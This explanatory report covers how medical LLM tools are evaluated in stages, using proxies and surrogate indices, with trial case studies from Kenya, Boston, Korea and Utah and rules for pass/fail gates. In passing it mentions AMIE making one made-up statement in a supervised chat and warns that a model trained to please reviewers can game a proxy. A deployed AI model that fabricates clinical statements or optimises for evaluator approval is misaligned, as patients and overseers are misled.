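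An evaluator can check the criterion in a trial that records, for each person, the proxy, the outcome and whether they had the tool. The usual method is a regression that predicts the outcome from the tool and the proxy. If having the tool still predicts the outcome after adjusting for the proxy, the proxy does not capture the tool's full effect. Failing to find this in a small trial is only weak evidence that the proxy is adequate. A trial that didn't record the outcome can't test the criterion.

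In the worst case, the tool improves the proxy and harms the patient, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. The clearest documented reversals come from online platforms, which run thousands of experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts, most of them from such companies. In one case, Facebook stopped using several quality signals, including some that demoted clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active than other users after two years.

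The experts thought such reversals were rare, and that published accounts exaggerate how common they are because a reversal makes a better story. Across 200 experiments at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decision as two months of data 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that a company gains more from running many short experiments than it loses because some of them are unreliable.

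Neither finding carries over easily to medicine. Many of the platforms' proxies were early measurements of the outcome itself, such as a week's activity instead of six months'. A reviewer's opinion of a care plan is a much less direct measure of a patient's recovery. A streaming service can also reverse a bad launch with little harm done, whereas a clinic may already have injured someone.

### Combining several early measures

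A single proxy often misses part of a tool's effect, so economists combine several. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets. The first comes from an experiment that records the early measures but ends before the outcome is known. The second comes from ordinary records and includes the same early measures and the eventual outcome, but doesn't include who had the tool. The researcher uses the second dataset to fit a model that predicts the outcome from the early measures, then applies the model to everyone in the experiment. The predicted outcome is the surrogate index, and the difference in the index between people with and without the tool estimates the long-term effect.

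In the simplest case, with a linear prediction, the estimate is

$$\hat{\tau} = \sum_j \hat{\gamma}_j \hat{\tau}_j$$

where $\hat{\tau}_j$ is the tool's effect on early measure $j$ in the experiment and $\hat{\gamma}_j$ is the weight of that measure in the records.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a chatbot helps patients recover within six months, but its trial lasts only one month. The hospital's older records show how recovery relates to two things the trial can measure.

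| Early measure | Chatbot's effect in the trial | Difference in recovery, from the records | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient reaches the right level of care within a week | +8 points | 10 points | 0.8 points |
| Patient still takes the prescribed treatment after a month | +5 points | 20 points | 1.0 point |
| Predicted effect on recovery | | | 1.8 points |

Suppose the chatbot also reassures some patients when their symptoms return, so they don't go back to the doctor. Suppose this lowers the recovery rate by 3 points, and neither early measure detects it. The true effect is −1.2 points, even though both measures improved and the index predicted a gain. A third measure, such as return visits by patients who got worse, might have revealed the problem.

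The method requires three assumptions. The groups in the experiment must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The early measures together must meet Prentice's criterion. The relationship between the early measures and the outcome must also be the same in the records as in the experiment. This last assumption could easily fail in the example. Patients who kept taking their medicine without prompting may also have looked after themselves in other ways, so the 20 points may overstate the benefit to patients whom a chatbot persuades to take it. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified method for cases like this, where the early measures and the outcome share unrecorded causes.

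Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, that was already known to have raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They used only the first six quarters of Riverside's data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, and took their weights from three other places in California. The index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. The average effect in those six quarters was 11.7 points, so anyone who assumed that the early benefit would last would have overestimated the long-term effect by more than 80%. With only one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 points, so the estimate depended heavily on how long the researchers waited.

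This result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable, since early employment is an obvious predictor of later employment. Results from a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, were less reassuring. Researchers compared the measured effects with estimates from ordinary user data, and Sigerson and colleagues report that the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. They add that the index often comes with a narrow margin of error, which covers statistical noise but not the chance that the assumptions are false.

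They conclude that validating an index requires at least some long experiments, though even a few are very useful. A company that learns the weights from experiments alone needs at least as many long experiments as the index has components. An index also tends to work only for the kinds of changes it was built on. One built from experiments with notifications could mislead a team changing a ranking algorithm. By the same reasoning, measures that predict recovery for users of a medication reminder may not do so for users of a diagnostic chatbot.

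A proxy can also stop predicting an outcome once people try to raise the proxy itself. One participant gave the example of a team that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then sends every user a notification on day 7. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60. A developer who trains a model to please expert reviewers runs the same risk.

### Which outcome assumptions should come first?

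Few evaluators have the resources to test every outcome assumption. The ranking in step 4 of staged evaluation relies on expert judgement, but Raman and colleagues also mention partial identification, a method for calculating the range of results compatible with the data when an assumption might be false. This range can make the ranking less dependent on judgement.

For a surrogate index, the range is easy to calculate. Athey and colleagues show that if the part of the tool's effect that bypasses the early measures is at most $c$ in either direction, and the other assumptions hold, the true effect is within $c$ of the index. In the invented example, the index was 1.8 points. If experts are confident that the chatbot's other effects on recovery are at most 1 point, the true effect is between 0.8 and 2.8 points, so the chatbot helps. If those effects could reach 3 points, the range is −1.2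 to 4.8, and the chatbot could be harmful. A trial of the assumption is worthwhile only if an unmeasured effect of more than 1.8 points is plausible.

A similar calculation for decision mediation usually gives a range too wide to be useful. In the *ChatBench* experiment on high-school mathematics, GPT-4o alone got 85% of questions right and people alone got 41%. Suppose every user submitted either the answer they would have given alone or the model's answer. Both would be right on at least 26% of questions (85 + 41 − 100), so users could score as low as 26% if they always chose the wrong answer when only one was right, and up to 100% if they always chose the right one. Because this range extends well below 41%, the two separate scores can't show whether the model helps. Only an experiment with users can show this, and it takes one session per person.

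Earlier evidence can move an assumption down the list if it comes from a similar tool and similar users. It can also move an assumption up: after the Nigerian study, an evaluator of another assistant for health workers has little reason to treat the workers' satisfaction as a sign of better care. The evaluator can test whether satisfaction and better care are linked or, more easily, choose a different measure.

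The ranking also has to allow for rare but serious harm, which an average can hide. Abaluck and colleagues asked physicians to estimate how much healthy life the patient would lose under each plan compared with the physician's own plan, and gave them reference points for adults. These included about two and a half hours for a needless antibiotic, nine weeks for untreated malaria and 23 years for failing to treat septic shock correctly. The average estimated loss under an unassisted plan was 1,018 hours, or about six weeks. Feedback reduced this loss by an estimated 147 hours, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 35 days to an increase of 23 days.

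One patient with septic shock shows why the estimate is so uncertain. A loss of 23 years, spread over 450 patients, adds about 450 hours to the average loss, three times the estimated benefit of the feedback. A study of this size can show that most plans barely improved, but not whether the LLM prevents or causes the occasional disaster. An evaluator who is worried about disasters should rank that assumption high even if it hardly affects average accuracy, and should deliberately test it on patients with dangerous conditions.

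An evaluator can sometimes split an assumption that is slow to test into parts and test only the uncertain one. In the dispute over high blood pressure in Kano, for example, it would take years to see whether the LLM's advice prevents strokes. But drug trials have already shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, and the physicians probably doubted that these patients would benefit from long-term treatment. If they doubted that the patients would keep taking the drugs, a trial could check prescriptions and blood pressure after six months. If most patients had stopped by then, the physicians would have been right to see little benefit in the advice.

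## What happened to systems evaluated in successive stages?

None of the systems described here went through the five steps that Raman and colleagues set out in May 2026. Patient visits had ended in most of the studies by the end of 2025, and nobody had filled in a BenchmarkCard or ranked the outcome assumptions. But researchers evaluated each system several times under increasingly realistic conditions, and the later studies revealed things the earlier ones had not.

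### AI Consult's first versions

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and near Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. AI Consult, a tool in Penda's electronic record system, sends the officer's notes to an LLM and displays its feedback.

Version 1, which Penda introduced in February 2024, required officers to click a button to get feedback. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases. The team gave 85 of the LLM's responses one of the top two scores on a five-point scale and found none harmful. But officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and the reviewers saw many cases where they had ignored correct advice. Scoring the LLM's responses without any users would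 not have revealed either problem.

Version 2, from January 2025, runs automatically whenever an officer finishes a section of the record. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks optional advice, and a red alert is a pop-up the officer must acknowledge.

Penda's staff first planned to call the LLM when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. In testing, they learned that by then the officer had often explained the next steps to the patient and was reluctant to change them, so they moved the calls earlier. They found another problem only after launch, when they watched officers at work and saw that the feedback was arriving too late. The system had slowed down because so many officers were using it at once, and Penda had to rewrite the software.

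### What physicians saw in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 of the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool recorded its alerts without displaying them, as in a silent trial. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

The hidden alerts let Penda measure whether visible alerts changed what clinicians did. At first they made little difference, and 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda's managers thought most of the alerts were sound, so in March they began a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. Respected colleagues coached the others, and each clinician learned how their share of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians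 who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

108 physicians rated the quality of care in the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In visits from March onwards, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. These reductions affect many visits, because the published figures imply that without the tool, about 35% of visits had a diagnostic error and 57% had a treatment error. In February, before the campaign, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. The campaign probably explains much of the improvement, but Penda was also fixing the software and adjusting the instructions to the LLM during February, so the study can't separate the effect of the campaign from the effect of those changes.

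The ratings are an imperfect measure of care. The physicians saw only the record, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. If a clinician examined a patient's chest but didn't write it down, a rater could easily have counted an error. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powered the tool, funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

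Korom and colleagues repeated the ratings with two LLMs in place of the physicians. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, compared with 13% fewer in the physicians' ratings. They suggest this may be because clinicians had been revising their notes to satisfy one LLM, so another LLM rated those notes too generously. A developer who had used only the cheaper LLM raters would have reported a larger benefit.

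Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not significant. Penda had this information for less than 40% of visits. Patients' behaviour after a visit can also be a misleading measure of its quality. Patients given a medicine that the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek more care elsewhere (8%) than those given only appropriate ones (12%), perhaps because some were pleased to get a prescription.

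### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients did better when their clinical officer had the tool. *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper in June 2026, almost a year after the last patient enrolled.

| | First study | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 |
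| Tool | AI Consult version 2, using GPT-4o | AI Consult version 2.0, using GPT-4o |
| Clinicians | 106, in 15 clinics | 103, in 16 clinics |
| Encouragement to follow the advice | Coaching and personal feedback from March | Nothing added for the trial |
| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in the records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |

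In the trial that followed the first study, Agweyu and colleagues tested a tool they call "almost identical" to the earlier one, not an improved version. The model may have differed slightly, because they name a May 2025 release of GPT-4o although patients began enrolling in April. Either the model changed during the trial or the date is wrong. Only four days separated the two studies, so the physicians' ratings from the first can't have decided whether the second went ahead.

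Both studies assigned clinicians at random, and the trial's main contribution was its follow-up of patients. Research assistants who didn't know which officers had the tool telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Two Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing whether the patient's officer had the tool.

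Of the 9,691 patients enrolled, the researchers lost contact with 90 and excluded another 254 who had seen more than one officer, leaving 9,347 for the main analysis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officer had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officer did not (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

### How can the adjusted result favour the tool?

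The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not. An odds ratio below 1 means failure was less likely with the tool. The raw ratio is 1.08, slightly in favour of working without it. The adjusted ratio of 0.77 means the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool.

The two results can differ because the researchers randomised officers, and some clinics ended up with far more patients in one group than in the other. At the Pipeline clinic, officers with the tool saw 90 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 585. At Zimmerman, the largest clinic in the trial, the numbers were 1,088 and 401. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because the patients are sicker, the group with the tool will have more failures even if the tool helps.

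An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) |

In each clinic, the tool reduces failures by a fifth. When the clinics' data are combined, the tool appears to increase failures by a fifth, because two thirds of the patients in its group came from the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

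Agweyu and colleagues' model gives each clinic its own underlying failure rate, so it mostly compares officers with colleagues in the same clinic. It also allows for differences between officers, so one officer with many patients and many failures doesn't dominate the result. The uneven spread of patients across clinics is probably the main reason the result changed direction, though differences between officers may also have contributed.

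The adjusted figure is the better estimate, because the raw one mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of the clinic. The adjusted figure is still not significant, though. The individual estimates favoured the tool in 14 of 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, which already favoured the tool.

Readers of different summaries of the trial could have come away with opposite impressions. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) described a 23% decrease in treatment failures. Both said the difference was not statistically significant, but neither explained why the raw rates and the 23% decrease point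 in different directions.

### Better notes and neglected alerts

In the trial, physicians again preferred the records of officers who had the tool. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the tool. This is useful confirmation because these reviewers were local and OpenAI had no role in the trial's design or analysis, though it had given Penda free computing credits and technical advice.

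However, officers could copy the LLM's suggestions into the record, so some of the higher ratings may have been for the LLM's writing rather than for anything the officer did differently. Measures of what officers did showed little change. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics when the officer had the tool and 79% when the officer did not. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, and officers without it did so in 5.5%. Neither difference was significant, nor were the differences in malaria prescriptions or in the care of malnourished children. Some of these comparisons involved very few patients, so they could have missed a moderate improvement.

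One difference was significant, with officers who had the tool classifying 50% of adults as at risk of type 2 diabetes and officers without it classifying 54%. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the LLM may have identified some of these patients as already having diabetes, which would make the lower figure an improvement rather than the shortcoming it seemed to be. They also looked at spending after the trial had ended and found that antibiotics cost about 15 US cents less per patient with the tool, while the LLM cost 4 cents per patient.

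The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the officers' responses. They judged 918 alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians thought the officer's choice was justified in only 284 cases.

These figures suggest that the problem in Kenya was different from the one in Nigeria, where more than a third of the LLM's recommendations would have moved the care plan further from the physician's. The advice in Kenya was mostly sound, but the officers often didn't act on all of it. However, the two studies judged advice by different standards. A reminder to record a detail that wouldn't change the treatment, for example, can be safe and appropriate without making any difference to the patient.

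The first study had already shown that officers followed more of the advice when Penda coached them. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives because they wanted to know how the tool performs under ordinary conditions. The two studies therefore tested different interventions, since the first combined the tool with a campaign to get officers to use it. The first study's results from February, before the campaign, may be a better guide to what a trial without one would find.

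### No effect, or an effect too small to detect?

One reading of the trial is that AI Consult improves records without improving patients' health. The raw failure rates were almost the same, prescribing barely changed, and patients were equally satisfied in both groups. Patients' reports in the first study also showed no significant benefit.

Alternatively, the tool may have a small benefit that the trial was too small to detect. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The adjusted estimate corresponds to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told reporters that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. His co-author Alastair Denniston pointed out that many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up whatever the officer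 does. Even much better decisions might therefore prevent few failures.

Earlier use of the tool could also have hidden a benefit in the trial. Penda had only slightly more than 100 clinical officers, so most of those in the trial had probably taken part in the first study, and some of the control group had probably used the tool for weeks. Korom and colleagues had found signs that clinicians learned from it. The share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. If officers in the control group remembered what they had learned, this would have reduced any difference between the groups.

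The trial could also have missed rare but important cases. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told reporters that a yellow alert led her to listen to the heart of a baby who seemed to have a cold. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed it, the baby might have seemed fine 14 days later, and the trial would not have recorded a failure. In the first study, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the tool produced several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs that the clinician could not see. But cases like these don't show how often the tool prevents serious harm, or whether it causes harm by distracting officers.

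The data are compatible with both readings, but they rule out the large benefit that the trial was designed to find. Nothing in the physicians' ratings from the first study indicated this. Korom and colleagues estimated that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda. A reader could easily have expected thousands of patients to recover sooner as a result, but the trial provides no good evidence that they would.

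The LLM costs only 4 cents a visit, so even a small benefit would matter in practice. If it prevents 5 failures per 1,000 patients, it costs about $8 for each failure prevented, not counting the software and training. A clinic might reasonably pay that. If it prevents none, the clinic is paying for better notes and perhaps cheaper antibiotics, which may still be worth the price.

### AMIE with actors

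Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Google DeepMind says it progressed from exam-style tests of an earlier model, MedPaLM, to simulated consultations with AMIE and then to a feasibility study with real patients.

In the first simulations, actors consulted either AMIE or a primary care physician by text message. Medical Economics' *Experimental AI technology outperforms doctors in taking medical histories, diagnosing conditions* reported that the comparison was blinded. PYMNTS's *Google Claims Healthcare AI More Empathetic, Accurate Than Real-Life Doctors* reported that the 149 scenarios came from Canada, the UK and India, and that AMIE did better than the physicians on 28 of 32 measures. This test was already more realistic than an exam because AMIE had to ask questions to find out what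 was wrong.

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* tested a later version of AMIE on managing an illness over several visits, comparing it with 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios. Specialists judged AMIE's reasoning about treatment to be at least as good as the physicians', within a set margin, and its plans to be more precise.

The simulations could not show whether sick people would agree to talk to the chatbot or whether their doctors would find the conversation useful. The physicians were also at a disadvantage, since few of them normally consult with patients by text message.

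### AMIE in a clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Up to five days before an urgent care appointment, patients answered AMIE's questions about their symptoms in a chat. AMIE presented some possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received a transcript and a summary before the appointment.

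In this single-arm study, every patient used the chatbot and there was no comparison group. Its main purpose was to find out whether AMIE could talk to real patients safely. A physician watched every chat live by screen sharing and had instructions to stop it if the patient was at risk of harming themselves or others, the chat caused serious distress, there was potential for clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. No physician had to stop a chat.

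Reports give different numbers of patients because they count different things. Brodeur and colleagues' preprint gives 100, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which describes the version published in *The Lancet* that October, gives 98. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) explain in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that 114 patients enrolled, 100 completed the chat, and 98 of those also attended their appointment. The right number is therefore 100 for the safety of the chats and 98 for anything that depends on the appointment.

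None of AMIE's 100 chats had a safety stop, but Live Well News reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six of them and noted one made-up statement. The supervising physician spoke to each patient after the chat and could correct errors then. In a product without a supervisor, patients would have gone to their appointments with those errors uncorrected. Even with no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of safety stops could be as high as about 3%.

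The clinic study also revealed practical limits that tests with actors could not. Recruitment was slower than expected, and the researchers raised the payment for a chat from $25 to $50. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60. They also had to use a computer instead of a phone and have English as their main language. Doctors who had read the transcript beforehand said it helped them prepare in 33 of 44 visits. This is encouraging, but those 44 visits were fewer than half of the 98 appointments.

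Brodeur and colleagues excluded patients with mental health complaints from the clinic study because nobody had tested AMIE on such complaints in the earlier simulations. This is a sensible use of successive stages, but it means the clinic study provides no evidence about those patients.

### How accurate was AMIE with real patients?

Eight weeks after each appointment, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in the patient's record. It was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its top three in 75%, and among its top seven in 90%. Which figure matters depends on who uses AMIE, since a doctor might welcome a list of seven possibilities but a patient at home would have trouble choosing between them.

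The doctors received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before seeing the patient, so the final diagnosis was not fully independent of AMIE. If a doctor adopted one of AMIE's suggestions without further tests, AMIE would count as correct whether or not it was. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam report that AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher when the final diagnosis rested on the doctor's judgement alone than when a test or specialist had confirmed it. The list may have influenced the doctors, or doctors may order fewer tests for illnesses that are easy to recognise. Accuracy remained high in the 46 cases that a test had confirmed, so influence on the doctors can't explain most of the result.

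Independent clinicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the doctors', without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the overall quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. But AMIE's plans were less practical and less cost-effective than the doctors', a weakness that had not stood out in the simulations.

Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam point out that AMIE could not examine the patients or see their medical records. Connecting AMIE to the records might therefore improve it more than training it on more consultations. The doctors had access to AMIE's summary, so the study compared AMIE alone with doctors who had AMIE's help. It can't show whether AMIE made the doctors better or worse.

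*Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the published paper, but its title claims more than a single-arm study can support. Only a study with a control group can show that AI improves these relationships. Patients were more positive about AI after the chat, and some doctors said in interviews that they had more time for discussion. Both might have been equally true if patients had filled in a good questionnaire before the appointment.

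### The next stage for AMIE

Schaekermann and Chen announced a randomised trial with Included Health, a US healthcare company, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (February 2026). The trial is meant to recruit patients across the United States and compare Google's system with standard practice in online care. If it goes as planned, it will provide the comparison that the Boston study lacked and include more varied patients and illnesses.

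Google has since said that the nationwide study is under way, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The strongest evidence on AMIE with real patients is therefore still the study of 100 chats, and nobody has yet shown that patients who use it fare better than those who don't.

Meanwhile, the system has changed. Google trained the original AMIE on simulated conversations, but the version in the Boston clinic was Gemini 2.5 Pro with detailed instructions and no special medical training. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, August 2026) presents a version that holds consultations by video. It reports a randomised study of this version, but the consultations were simulated.

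Returning to actors was reasonable because a chatbot that uses video and audio to assess how patients move and breathe can make mistakes that a text chatbot can't. But the name AMIE now covers several systems at different stages of evaluation. A hospital considering the video version could not rely on the safety record from Boston, because the patients there communicated only by typing.

### A chatbot for kidney patients

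A small Korean study moved from expert scoring to a trial much faster. Hwang (2026) describes a chatbot for people on dialysis, who must manage a complicated diet and many medicines. In the first phase, 15 clinical experts scored four LLMs' answers to 60 questions written by patients. ChatGPT-4o scored highest for accuracy and safety, and its answers were the easiest to read, so the researchers used GPT-4o for the chatbot.

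The researchers built two versions of the chatbot. Both searched the same collection of medical information before answering, but only the personalised version also used the patient's own clinical data. From October to December 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 45 patients at three hospitals to the personalised chatbot, the general chatbot or standard care. The main measure was how much information patients still felt they needed about medicines, diet and diagnosis after four weeks.

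Forty-two patients finished, 14 in each of the three groups. Patients with the personalised chatbot had less remaining need for information on medicines and diet than those with the general one (2.9 against 3.9 on a five-point scale). They also had less need than patients with standard care, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The gap between the two chatbots was larger than the gap between the personalised chatbot and standard care. This implies that patients with the general chatbot did no better than those with no chatbot, and perhaps slightly worse, although it used the model that the experts had rated highest. With 14 patients per group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Still, the scoring phase had compared the LLMs only with one another, so it could not have shown whether any of them would improve on standard care.

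The trial also showed that newer dialysis patients were more likely to use the chatbots actively. Nine of the ten patients who had been on dialysis for one to three years were active users, compared with five of the 18 who had been on it for four years or more. Experienced patients may already have known most of the answers. The experts could not have found this difference by scoring answers. It suggests that a larger trial should concentrate on newer patients. Hwang estimates that such a trial would need 50 to 55 people per group. It would also need to record patients' health, since a patient can feel well informed about their diet and still not follow it.

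## What result should let a system move on?

Raman and colleagues let an evaluator move on to the outcome assumptions once the performance gaps from the task assumptions are "sufficiently small", and they leave practitioners to decide how small that is. No single number would suit every product, because a 5-point drop matters more in a chatbot that advises people with chest pain than in one that gives a clinic's opening hours. But the practitioner has to set the limit before seeing the results, as with the margin in an equivalence test. Such a limit is a gate, a result fixed in advance that a system must reach to enter the next stage.

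### What must a gate fix beforehand?

For the medical assistant in the opening case, a complete gate might look like this. The details are invented.

| Part of the gate | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of conversations in which the model recommends the right level of care, as judged by two independent doctors |
| Margin | The whole 95% interval must be above 80% |
| Subgroups | The same rule applies separately to people over 65 and to people writing in a second language |
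| Sample | 400 new conversations overall and 400 from each subgroup |
| Who decides | The clinic's medical director, who signs a record of the decision |
| If the system fails | The developer may try twice more, with new conversations each time, and patients keep using the clinic's telephone line |

Whether a system passes can depend on how agreement is measured. In Utah, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs. For the first 250 patients, doctors review each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, as Healthesystems explains. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over five months the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. When they asked for more information instead, another doctor looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the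 renewal appropriate. With a pass mark of 95%, the system would have failed on the first doctor's judgment alone but passed if approval from either doctor was enough. The second measure is lenient by design, because approvals were not reviewed again, so a second opinion could only raise the rate.

For the margin, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends that clinical and development teams agree on thresholds for each application according to its risk, and warns against universal cut-offs. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers default thresholds for systems that predict a patient's risk, but only as starting values for users to adjust. One default is that trivial changes in how a hospital codes a record should alter fewer than 5% of the system's decisions.

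Their three possible verdicts are more widely useful than their numbers. A system passes if the whole 95% confidence interval is on the acceptable side of the threshold and fails if the whole interval is on the other side. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the evaluator needs more data. With a threshold of 80%, an interval from 76% to 84% would be inconclusive. If the only options are "pass" and "fail", the evaluator may be tempted to count such a result as a pass.

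Subgroups need their own thresholds because an average can hide a group that the system serves badly. When Bellibatlu and colleagues tested a model on 99,492 hospital records of patients with diabetes, it easily passed the coding test, but its AUC was 26 points higher in the best-served group than in the worst-served one, and their default limit is 5 points. They reasonably don't count groups of fewer than 30 patients, because the estimates would be too unreliable. But this leaves the smallest groups without protection, so a gate should also include a rule on whether the evaluator must recruit more of these patients or the product must exclude them for now.

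Many evaluators don't collect the necessary information. *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities* (van Kessel, Carter and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) proposes a separate limit on toxic output for each language that a chatbot supports, so that good results in English can't make up for bad ones in another language.

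Someone other than the developer should choose the sample of test cases. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) simulated developers declaring the mix of cases their system would meet, and drew the test cases from that mix. When developers tilted the mix towards easy cases, an unacceptable system's average chance of passing rose from 0.2% to 46%. An LLM can answer the same question differently each time, so van Kessel and colleagues want evaluators to collect several answers to each question.

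The people who decide whether a system moves on may have an interest in the result. The doctors who reviewed the Utah renewals worked for Doctronic, though the state has since begun an independent review. The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and called for its immediate suspension. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) would require a named clinical owner and a named technical owner for each move to a new phase. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (Liang, 2026) recommends recording who approved a release and any exceptions they made. Anyone who changes a threshold should have to justify the change, since it can matter as much as changing the model.

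Finally, failing a test must have a consequence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a company's planned updates to AI medical software in advance, under the terms in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The company commits to acceptance criteria before making the update, and the FDA recommends testing on data not used in training. If an update can't meet the criteria, the company needs to make a new submission, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains.

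The gate's criteria must also state what people will use if the system does not pass. deVadoss points out that a regulator who counts only the AI's failures will always favour withdrawing it, even when switching to the human replacement is worse than tolerating those failures. If patients would otherwise get no advice, that lack of advice is one drawback of a strict gate.

### What happens when a system faces several gates?

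Because a gate relies on a sample, it will sometimes stop a sound system and sometimes pass a flawed one. Suppose each of four gates passes a sound system 90% of the time. If the results are independent, the chance of passing all four is

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

so about one sound system in three fails somewhere. In practice, the results may be related, because a system that is comfortably above one threshold may be comfortably above the others too. The chance of passing all four could therefore be as high as 90%, and it can't be lower than 60%, since four risks of 10% add up to at most 40%. To give a sound system a 90% chance overall with independent results, each gate would have to pass it about 97% of the time.

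An extra gate helps against a particular flaw only if it can detect that flaw. If four independent gates could all detect a flaw and each had a 5% chance of missing it, the flaw would get past all four only about 6 times in a million. But the stages test different assumptions. Tests on conversations alone cannot reveal that patients ignore a chatbot's advice, and if only the behavioural study can detect the problem, the flawed system still has a 5% chance of reaching deployment. Each extra gate also gives a sound system another chance to fail, so a few gates with large samples are usually better than many with small ones.

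### What happens when a system tries again?

A developer whose system fails will usually change it and try again. If every version is still flawed and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through in five independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

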